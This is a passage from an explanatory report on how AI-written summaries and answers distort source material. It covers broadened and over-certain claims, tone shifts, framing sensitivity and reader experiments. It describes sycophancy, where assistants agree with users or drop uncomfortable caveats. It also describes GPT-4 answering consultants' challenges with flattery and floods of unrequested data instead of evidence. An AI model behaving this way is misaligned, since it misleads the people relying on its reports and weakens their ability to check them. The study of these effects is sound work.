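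ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the generic statements even higher ratings than laypeople did. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a medium-sized effect, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic form, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic form 52% of the time. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the human participants. These ratings of single sentences don't measure how often either model broadens a summary, but they are consistent with the earlier results.

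An assistant can also overstate a finding by faithfully summarising an abstract that states it more strongly than the discussion does. Many journal articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have access only to the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly the main result was claimed in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of 14,149 articles. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The sections differed little in the journals covering the humanities and the social sciences.

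Thelwall did not test any summaries, and he relied on one model's ratings without comparing them with human judgments. The claim that models with access only to abstracts will be overconfident is an inference. Still, the finding affects how to read Peters and Chin-Yee's results, because they compared 4,300 of their 4,900 summaries with abstracts, some of which may already have made stronger claims than their articles.

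### Claims that become more certain

Belem and colleagues studied certainty with more recent models. If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change between an original $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$ is

$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$,

and the distortion rate is the share of cases in which $\delta$ is not zero. They did not try to measure $c$ itself. GPT-5.4-mini compared each pair of texts in both orders, as described above, and the researchers counted a pair as unchanged if the two answers pointed in opposite directions.

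They checked this judge against 129 people who compared 240 pairs of texts. The people often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average of the human answers, while a typical participant's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable guide to how readers in general would react, but it detects many shifts that some readers would miss.

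The main tests used single sentences so that missing or invented content would not affect the measurement. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings, once as a paraphrase and once in the style of a *New York Times* report. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. The certainty changed in 37.5 to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, 44 to 75% of the news versions and 12.5 to 38% of the X-ray sentences. Human-written news reports of the scientific findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but the comparison is loose because the journalists had different information and goals.

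The researchers then ran the task with the most distortion in each field on larger models. In the table, the "weaker" columns are the total rate minus the "stronger" rate:

| Model | News: stronger | News: weaker | X-ray paraphrase: stronger | X-ray paraphrase: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
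| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Most models made claims stronger more often than weaker, typically by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in the main tests. GPT-5.4 was a clear exception when writing news, weakening scientific findings about twice as often as it strengthened them. Llama 3.3 70B also weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them. The judge comes from the same family as the GPT models, which might have biased it in their favor, but an older classifier ranked the three GPT models tested in the same order.

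A summary can't do much to strengthen a claim that is already certain or weaken one that is already very tentative. To check whether this explained the imbalance, Belem and colleagues split the sentences by their original certainty. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50 to 75% of the least certain scientific findings, but the models weakened only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones, so this limit doesn't fully explain the imbalance. The pattern is especially concerning for principals because tentative claims are often the ones that call for further investigation before a decision.

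These figures are for rewritten sentences, and summaries of whole documents may differ. A further test used 500 academic abstracts and included a summarising task. Of the claims the judge could match, 15 to 25% changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In 800 full X-ray reports, only 2 to 5% changed. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they have not checked the claim matching against human judgments.

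Adding instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty cut the distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equally common. That removes the average bias, but in these tasks each claim a principal reads in a summary still has about a 40% chance of showing the wrong level of certainty.

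Making a model's output less random is not a dependable remedy either, because it may reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. In another study, the least random setting increased distortion of certainty by 9 to 20%. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so the results can both be right.

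### Changes in tone and emphasis

Alessa and colleagues measured tone by having GPT-4o-mini label each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the source:

$\varphi_{\text{frame}} = \dfrac{|\{i : f_s^{(i)} \neq f_c^{(i)}\}|}{n}$,

where $f_c^{(i)}$ is the label of source text $i$, $f_s^{(i)}$ is the label of its summary, $n$ is the number of summaries, and the top line counts those for which the two labels differ.

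They also measured whether summaries favour the beginning of the source. They split each source into thirds and used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to calculate how similar the summary is to each third. A summary counts as biased towards early text if its similarity to the beginning, $s_b$, exceeds its similarity to the middle, $s_m$, by more than a threshold $\alpha$, which they set at 0.05:

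$\psi_{\text{pri}} = \dfrac{|\{i : s_b^{(i)} - s_m^{(i)} > \alpha\}|}{n}$.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports higher rates for both measures than its first version did. The first version covered four models, GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3-mini, which summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. In a reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported results for two more models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B. Averaging these with the original results gives exactly the published figures.

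| Measure | First version | Published version | The two added models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone changed | 21.86% | 26.42% | 35.5% |
| Early text favoured | 5.94% | 10.12% | 18.5% |

The increase therefore comes entirely from the two added models. All six models tested are small or old by 2026 standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would change the tone. However, they give no reason to assume that newer models are better, since the two added models are more recent than the others.

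Labelling errors can also look like changes in tone. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customer's own star rating for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, the two texts would get different labels about 15% of the time even if the tone had not changed. Three of the four original models had rates of 14.5 to 16% on reviews. The errors are probably not independent, because the two texts have much the same content, so some of those changes will be real. But labelling errors alone could produce similar rates, so the rates on reviews can't be taken at face value.

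The measure of early-text bias also ignores the end of the source, and its 0.05 threshold is a rule of thumb. Summaries were on average slightly more similar to the beginning than to the middle, and the difference was statistically significant for every model tested for it. But the opening of a text may deserve more attention. Alessa and colleagues argued that every part of an interview is equally valid, and the academic overseeing the peer review replied that summarising it would then be pointless. A reviewer argued that a change of tone or emphasis can be reasonable editorial judgment, and noted that the study had no human summaries for comparison.

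### Fifteen ways to correct a summary

The first version also tested 18 ways to reduce these problems. Three of them concern fact-checking the news. The other 15 apply to summaries: five change the instructions, two summarise the source in parts, two reorder it, and six change how the model chooses each word. The table shows the results of five of them for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Early text favoured, reviews |
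|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Give each third of the source equal space | 15.1% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness after each word (Mirostat) | 13.8% | 31.3% | 15.5% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 27.0% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 24.9% | 18.4% |
| Instruct the model to stay neutral and cover everything | 15.2% | 21.0% | 22.9% |

The best result on tone in reviews is a gain of 0.9 percentage points, or nine reviews in a thousand, and the same method made results worse for interviews. Making negative words less likely is also dangerous for a decision-maker, because reporting bad news usually requires them.

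Telling a model to stay neutral cut the rate of tone changes in reviews from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3-mini, but raised it from 14.9% to 24.0% for the smaller Llama model. Anyone who adopts such an instruction would have to test it on the model they use, and again after any upgrade.

The measured bias towards early text increased in 89 of the 90 combinations of remedy, model and type of text, even when the model had to give each third of the source equal space. It seems more likely that the measure partly reflects something else, such as openings that sum up what follows, than that almost every remedy made the bias worse, since many of the remedies made summaries more similar to all three parts of the source.

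### Whether summaries err in one direction

Tone did not change in a single direction. The table gives the average shares for the four original models, as a percentage of all summaries:

| Change of tone | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Positive to neutral | 2.2% | 10.4% |
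| Negative to positive | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In interviews, the most common changes were from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative. In reviews, positive texts most often became neutral. Summaries were more positive than their source in 13.6% of interviews and more negative in 10.2%. For reviews, the figures were 8.2% and 11.8%. The table does not show how many texts began in each category, so part of the difference may arise only because there are more positive reviews than positive interviews.

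Review summaries can also be too positive. About 4% of reviews had a neutral or negative tone but a positive summary. Alessa and colleagues used changes of this rarer kind in their experiment on purchases, so its result does not apply to a typical change of tone.

Changes in scope and certainty are more predictable. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 and narrowed 3. Most models also increased certainty more often than they reduced it, although GPT-5.4's news rewriting shows that this depends on the model and the task. A principal who knows nothing else about an assistant should therefore suspect that its summaries make claims too broad and, with less confidence, too certain. Changes in tone have no similarly predictable direction, and none of these measures covers severity, so someone reading a summary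 of an incident report has to look at how the report itself describes the harm.

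## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A decision-maker who doubts a summary can question the assistant that wrote it, but the wording of the question also affects the answer, because a language model responds to all the text it receives. The answer can change if the question describes the same odds as a loss instead of a gain, reveals the asker's opinion, or disputes an earlier reply.

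### The same odds as a gain or a loss

People choose differently when a problem describes lives saved instead of deaths, and language models often do too. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this on advice about health, money, careers and legal claims. They gave each of 240 scenarios four different chances of success, from 20% to 80%, and worded each case three ways: as a gain (for example, an 80% chance of success), as a loss (a 20% chance of not succeeding) and neutrally. Seven models answered each version separately with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

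For each combination $i$ of scenario, probability and model, the measure of change is

$C_i = \mathbb{I}[y_i^G \neq y_i^L]$,

which is 1 if the recommendation under gain wording, $y_i^G$, differs from the one under loss wording, $y_i^L$, and 0 if they match. Of the 6,644 combinations with valid answers to all three versions, 2,153 (32.41%) changed:

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Number of changes |
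|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| Any other change to or from "uncertain" | | 129 |
| Yes and no, in either order | | 42 |

Only 0.63% of all combinations reversed directly between yes and no, so the models would look almost perfectly stable in a test that counted only those reversals. But a shift between "uncertain" and "no" also matters to a principal, who has reason to find out more after "uncertain" but may drop the matter after "no". In at least 92% of the changes, the loss wording produced the less favourable answer.

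GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases, and the other six models did so in 22 to 33%. Randomness explains little of this. When Zhang and colleagues repeated conversational versions of the prompts with three of the models, answers disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons between identical wordings and 34.32% of comparisons between opposite wordings.

Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the rate at which answers changed from 34.20% to 6.68%, about the level of ordinary randomness. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and rely on them cut it only to 22.83%. Hwang and colleagues, who tested mostly small models on other kinds of framing, found that simple instructions made the models more sensitive to framing. A principal asking about odds should therefore give both probabilities ("an 80% chance that the balances match and a 20% chance that they don't"). This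 makes the advice more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

### Whether more information removes the effect

An assistant that has read more about the options might depend less on the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand tested this by having six models choose between a safe option and a gamble. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, or none at all. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording:

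| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

A gap counted as closed only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only 2 of the 18 model-and-card combinations met this criterion (GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two). Including paraphrased scenarios in the analysis raised the count to 6. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

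Even the improvements may overstate the benefit of reading more. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, which could have pushed models towards the safe option regardless of the wording. The prompt without cards also had a different format.

All six models answered directly. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which they were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. This is encouraging because many current assistants are reasoning models. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also reasoning models, and each changed its advice in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases. The finding by Ge and colleagues may not apply to the questions a principal usually asks, because it comes from tests of risky choices, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked for advice and allowed "uncertain"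 as an answer.

### When the asker has a view

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In tests for *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% depending on the model. Whether users claimed to be beginners or experts made little difference.

The judging rules for *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, distinguish a first verdict that already leans towards the user's choice from a later reversal under pressure without any new reason. A decision-maker can notice a reversal by comparing the two replies, but has nothing to compare with a first reply that leans their way.

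Training is part of the cause. Developers often train assistants to earn high scores from a reward model, which learns from people's preferences between answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested publicly available reward models on prompts that contained a biased claim, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers sampled for each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

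An AI can agree with a user without saying anything false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists the forms this can take, including leaving out an uncomfortable caveat (an omission) and matching the user's level of confidence (a certainty shift). *FIGS* has a rule for replies that open with the user's favoured conclusion and mention the constraint only later. A principal keen to finish the billing project might read "Yes, you can switch off on Friday" and stop before the bracketed note about twelve failing accounts.

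An assistant may adapt its answer to the asker's views even when the asker hasn't stated them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers to invented users matched the unstated political views it could infer about them. According to *Recalling Too Well* (2026), memory systems that condense past chats can also amplify agreement with the user. A version that kept the assistant's own position in its notes was less sycophantic than any off-the-shelf system in the test, and recalled facts equally well.

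Having the source documents seems to help, but not enough. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that grounding answers in evidence reduced sycophancy, but that the rate of sycophancy depended more on the question than on the model. The rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8 to 5.5% for other categories. An assistant's average score is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a particular question.

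*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the situation of a decision-maker with a fixed record. The researchers gave eight models the same clinical trial abstracts with opposite questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged whether each answer reported a higher, lower, equal or uncertain outcome. Opposite questions led to the same conclusion in 72.0% of 6,614 pairs, compared with 76.2% when the positive question was asked twice. The opposite wording therefore added about 4 points to a disagreement rate that was already 24%.

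The difference was larger in four-turn conversations, in which the asker moved from a question to hearsay and then to a decision. Oppositely worded conversations agreed 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for repeated ones. Answers to opposite questions were also about as similar in vocabulary and citations as answers to repeated questions, so a reader who skims two answers and sees the same references could easily miss that they reach different conclusions.

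These experiments measured answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how much a stated view would bias a full summary. It would be safer to leave the opinion out of a request such as "summarise the log, which I think shows we're ready".

### When the asker disputes the answer

An obvious way to check an assistant's answer is to ask the assistant to defend it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried this with GPT-4 while analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

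When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more supporting statistics and information. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also mentions large volumes of unrequested data and analyses, which could overwhelm users into overriding their own judgment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the figure of 72 may include only those who tried to check the output.

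Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He argues that a business student might likewise defend their approach against a professor. This is a fair point, because challenging a sound recommendation ought to bring out the evidence for it. But the consultants could not tell from the replies alone whether they were getting evidence or just persuasive language.

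Assistants can also have the opposite fault and back down when the user has offered no new reason. So whether an assistant stands by its claim that all balances match or backs down is only weak evidence of whether they do. The principal learns more by asking which log entry supports the claim and then opening it. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat and using separate "judge agents" to criticise the output. However, the tests on clinical notes showed that such judges are a weak defence against omissions.

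### The paired-question check

Suppose the principal of the billing project asks, "What shows that we can switch off the old system?" The assistant replies that 1,188 of 1,200 accounts have moved, the work is on schedule, the agents redid 38 failed accounts, and the old licence ends in 30 days. A colleague asks, "What shows that we can't switch it off yet?" The assistant replies that 12 accounts are still failing, the agents switched off the balance check for 200 accounts, and two customers were charged twice.

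Both answers are true and come from the same log. With the earlier weights for the switch-off decision (5 for the disabled check, 3 for the failing accounts and 1 for everything else), their coverage is:

| Answer | Facts included | Equal weights | Decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the first question | 4 of 10 | 40% | 25% |
| To the second question | 3 of 10 | 30% | 56% |
| Both together | 7 of 10 | 70% | 81% |

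The second answer is more useful, but it leaves out the refunds, so the double charges look unresolved. Neither answer mentions the contractor's login, because neither question is about security.

A principal can use opposite questions deliberately:

1. Turn the decision into a claim and ask about it both ways: "Is it true that we can safely switch off the old system now?" and "Is it false that we can safely switch off the old system now?" *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses this symmetrical form because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound as if it expects a yes.
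2. Leave out any opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding that sycophancy increases as users go from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction.
3. Give the assistant the same record each time, start a new conversation for each question, and switch off any memory of past chats. State any probability in both forms.
4. Ask each question three times and compare the answers.
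5. Ask for the facts on each side, with the log entry for each. Combine the two lists and look up the entries that matter most.

The answers to the true/false pair can be read as follows:

| "Is it true...?" | "Is it false...?" | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The assistant consistently supports switching off |
| No | Yes | The assistant consistently opposes switching off |
| Yes | Yes | The assistant may be agreeing with whatever the question proposes |
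| No | No | The assistant may be leaning towards "no" |
| Uncertain | Yes or no | The wording may affect whether the assistant commits itself |

A model may answer "yes" both to a question and to its opposite. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini got only 31.6% of questions right when the correct answer, in a narrative clinical guideline, was "no". In one case it answered "yes" although the source stated that the treatment "provides no added benefit". But *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* cites an experiment in which models leaned towards "no", so a wrong answer is not necessarily a "yes".

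The repeats in step 4 show whether a mismatch comes from the wording or from chance. In Yun and colleagues' study, opposite questions led to different conclusions only slightly more often than repeated ones (28% against 24%), so a single mismatch would be weak evidence that the wording mattered. In Zhang and colleagues' study the figures were 34% and 7%, so a mismatch would usually be due to the wording. If all three answers to one question agree but contradict all three answers to its opposite, the wording is the likely cause.

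Comparing the six answers can't reveal a fact the assistant never received. If the log it received had no entry about the balance check, all six could agree and still be wrong.

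## Testing whether decisions follow the summary

The checks described so far compare one text with another. They can show that a summary omits the disabled balance check, or that an assistant's answer depends on the question, but not whether anyone would decide differently. A cautious principal might ask about balances before switching off any billing system, in which case the omission would only lead to an extra email. Measuring how much a summary affects decisions requires an experiment with readers.

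Such an experiment measures the *decision shift*, which is the difference between the decisions of people who read the summary and those of comparable people who read the source record. If a share $p_S$ of the summary's readers approve a proposal, and a share $p_R$ of the record's readers approve it, then

$D = p_S - p_R$.

### Setting up the test

For the billing project, the test could run as follows:

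1. Fix the record. Take the agents' log as it stood when the principal had to decide, and the summary that the assistant wrote from it.
2. Recruit people who resemble the usual readers of such summaries, and assign each of them at random to the log or the summary.
3. Ask everyone the same neutral question, such as "Should the company switch off the old system now or keep it running?", and record how long they take.
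4. Compare the share who would switch it off in each group.

Without random assignment, the comparison would mean little, because people who choose to open the log are probably more careful than people who don't and might decide differently regardless of what they read.

The readers of the log need enough time to read all of it. Someone with ten minutes for several hundred entries will skim, and the test will then compare the summary with a skimmed log. That comparison is useful if principals would only ever skim, but it doesn't show what the whole record supports.

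A summary that shifts decisions may improve them. Readers of the log might miss the balance check, while a good summary might put it in the first line. To tell whether a summary makes decisions better or worse, the test needs a standard of correctness, such as the verdict of experts with unlimited time or a past case with a known outcome.

Even a complete and neutral summary is shorter than its source and usually simpler, which could change decisions by itself. *Shaping Choices* (2025) examines AI-simplified language together with framing effects for this kind of decision. A third group that reads a careful human-written summary would help separate the effect of shortening the record from the effect of the assistant's wording and omissions.

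### How many readers the test needs

Suppose half the readers of the log would approve the switch-off, and the test should be able to detect a rise to 65% among readers of the summary. The usual formula for the number of readers in each group is

$n = \dfrac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_R(1-p_R) + p_S(1-p_S)}\right)^2}{(p_S - p_R)^2}$,

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two shares. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5% significance level, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning that four out of five such tests would detect a shift of this size. With $p_R = 0.5$, $p_S = 0.65$ and $\bar{p} = 0.575$, the two terms in the top line are 1.370 and 0.582. Their sum squared is 3.81, and dividing by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ gives 169.3, so each group needs 170 readers.

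The number rises steeply as the shift gets smaller:

| Approval by readers of the record | Approval by readers of the summary | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 65% | 170 |
| 50% | 75% | 58 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 |

Few organisations can find 340 qualified people to judge one billing project. With 20 readers per group, the test would reliably detect only a jump in approval from 50% to about 90%. A non-significant difference would also be weak evidence that the summary is harmless. Even with 170 readers per group, if half of each group approved the project, the result would still be compatible with a true shift of up to about 11 points in either direction.

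A study needs fewer readers if each one judges several projects, with every project shown as a log to some readers and as a summary to others. Decisions by the same reader tend to be similar, so ten decisions by one reader provide less information than one decision by each of ten readers. If $m$ is the number of decisions per reader and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten projects and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so each group needs 476 decisions, or 48 readers. Using several projects also reduces the risk that the result depends on the peculiarities of one.

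The results for each project are worth checking as well as the average approval rate, because an assistant that makes some projects look better than they are and others worse could change many decisions without changing the average.

### Search summaries that take a side

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on AI summaries and readers' opinions. It showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, with four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral.

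About 400 participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the same results, with an instruction to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy, all on six-point scales.

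The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people towards its own position, compared with the group that saw none. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

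Attitudes shifted by about 0.4 points in each direction on the six-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two people who read opposite summaries of the same page would therefore end up about half a standard deviation apart on average. The shifts would matter most for people who were nearly undecided. If people approved something whenever their attitude crossed a threshold, and half of them were already above it, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would raise approval from 50% to about 60%.

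Effects on intentions and policy support were weaker and less consistent. Only the summaries of harms had a clear effect, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two kinds of summary, so this apparent advantage may be due to chance. Participants rated the summaries of harms as more useful but trusted both kinds about equally.

Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than summaries in the middle. The difference was small (0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms), and only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Placement did not clearly affect intentions or policy support.

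Summaries of benefits changed attitudes less among people more familiar with the topic. Each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale reduced the effect by 0.19 points, about half its average size, while each extra point of general trust in AI increased it by 0.25 points. Summaries of harms changed attitudes by similar amounts regardless of familiarity or trust, but they had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page, so the page may have influenced the answers. They also adjusted the main results for both, which can bias the estimates if the page influenced the answers.

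Unlike in the reader test above, all the participants had the full record of twelve results in front of them, and the summary added no new information. Its effect therefore came from emphasis and repetition, and it occurred even though four headlines on the same page supported the opposite conclusion. A principal who receives only the summary doesn't see those headlines, so the effect might be larger.

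Other features of the experiment could make the effect larger than it would be in practice. Few assistants have instructions to present only one side. Participants could not click on the results, and half of them finished the study, including the questionnaire, in less than about four and a half minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a slanted summary can influence people who have the balancing facts available, but it can't show how much an ordinary summary influences them.

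### History summaries with no instruction to take a side

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested summaries that GPT-4o wrote without any political instruction. The 1,912 participants read about two events in American history: the Seattle general strike of 1919, and student protests in 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. One group read text from Wikipedia. A second read GPT-4o's default summaries, written after the model was given the role of "historian and teacher". The other two read summaries that GPT-4o was prompted to make liberal or conservative. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

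Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the averages were:

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| AI, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| AI, liberal prompt | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| AI, conservative prompt | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

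The default summaries moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. The liberal summaries affected liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, but the conservative ones had a statistically clear effect only on conservatives. The default summaries had no clear effect within any of the three groups, and the overall difference of 0.1 points is small, so the finding about default summaries is less certain.

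Wikipedia was also not the source for the default summaries. The experiment compared two accounts of the same events, and it can't show which was more balanced. If Wikipedia's text were slightly conservative, the default summaries might be closer to a neutral account. The experiment does support the claim that two accurate accounts can leave readers with different opinions even when nobody asked for a slant.

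Conversation seems to have a similar effect. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people talked freely with a model that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither while they worked on political tasks. Those who talked with a biased model were more likely to adopt its opinions and to make decisions that matched them. This setup is closer to a decision-maker questioning an assistant than to one reading a finished summary.

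### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues, whose measurements of tone appear in an earlier section, also tested whether a change of tone affects purchases. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. People chose to buy in about 84% of cases after reading a summary and in about 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.

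The published paper's abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, and UC San Diego's news article about the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, repeats the figure. The 32 is a difference in percentage points (84 minus 52). In relative terms, people were about 62% more likely to buy, since 84 divided by 52 is 1.62.

Every summary in the experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. UC San Diego describes these changes as extreme, and, as noted earlier, they occurred in only about 4% of reviews. If only those summaries affected purchases, each raising them by 32 points, purchases would rise by an average of 1.2 points across all reviews. The true average effect could be negative, because summaries more often turned positive reviews neutral, which might put buyers off.

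The sample of 70 people is less of a problem than it might seem. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78 for the difference in purchases, which must be based on more than one decision per person because the statistic for a two-by-two table can't exceed the number of observations. If the two conditions had equal numbers of decisions, a statistic of 78 would require about 660 decisions, or nine to ten per person. An ordinary chi-squared test treats those decisions as independent, which exaggerates the certainty of the result. But even with one decision per person, the same percentages would give a statistic of about 8, which is still significant at the 1% level.

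The more serious limit is that no group in the experiment read a faithful summary. Some of the effect could come from reading a short, tidy text instead of a rambling review, although tone probably explains much of it, given the size of the gap. A reviewer also asked how much a summary must alter the original to affect a decision, since the rate of altered summaries is hard to interpret without knowing that. Alessa and colleagues agreed that this remains unknown.

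### Speed and mental effort

Field data can show how people decide when they spend their own money. *The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* (2025) compared changes in behaviour over time between groups on two Chinese shopping-deal platforms, Zdm and Sqkb. AI summaries made consumers decide faster and hesitate less, by amounts that varied with the price and type of product. The platforms did not assign summaries at random, so the result depends on how well the comparison groups match.

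Faster decisions are a benefit when the summary is good, but hesitating over a bad one may lead a reader to open the full review. A principal who reads "99% complete" without hesitation has little reason to open the log. Decision time is therefore worth recording in a reader test.

A tired or overloaded reader may also be easier to influence. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot give classic choice problems to 1,648 people, 548 of them in the framing study. Before choosing, half answered simple yes/no questions in a chat about, for example, music. The other half had to compare several performers by fee, rating and number of shows, and remember the details.

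The researchers report effect sizes on a statistical scale, Cohen's $h$. The table converts them into the share of people who would choose an option under one wording if 50% chose it under the other:

| Problem | After a simple chat | After a demanding chat |
|---|---|---|
| A gamble described by gains or losses | 60% | 83% |
| Public transport, with or without a mention of sustainability | 61% | 77% |
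| Restaurant distance in miles or in minutes | 64% | 57% |

Only the 83% and 77% differ significantly from 50%. The study had about 137 people per group, too few to reliably detect a shift to 60%, so the simple chats may have had a modest framing effect that the test missed. The demanding chat made the effect much larger for the first two problems, but the effect for the third was unclear with either kind of chat.

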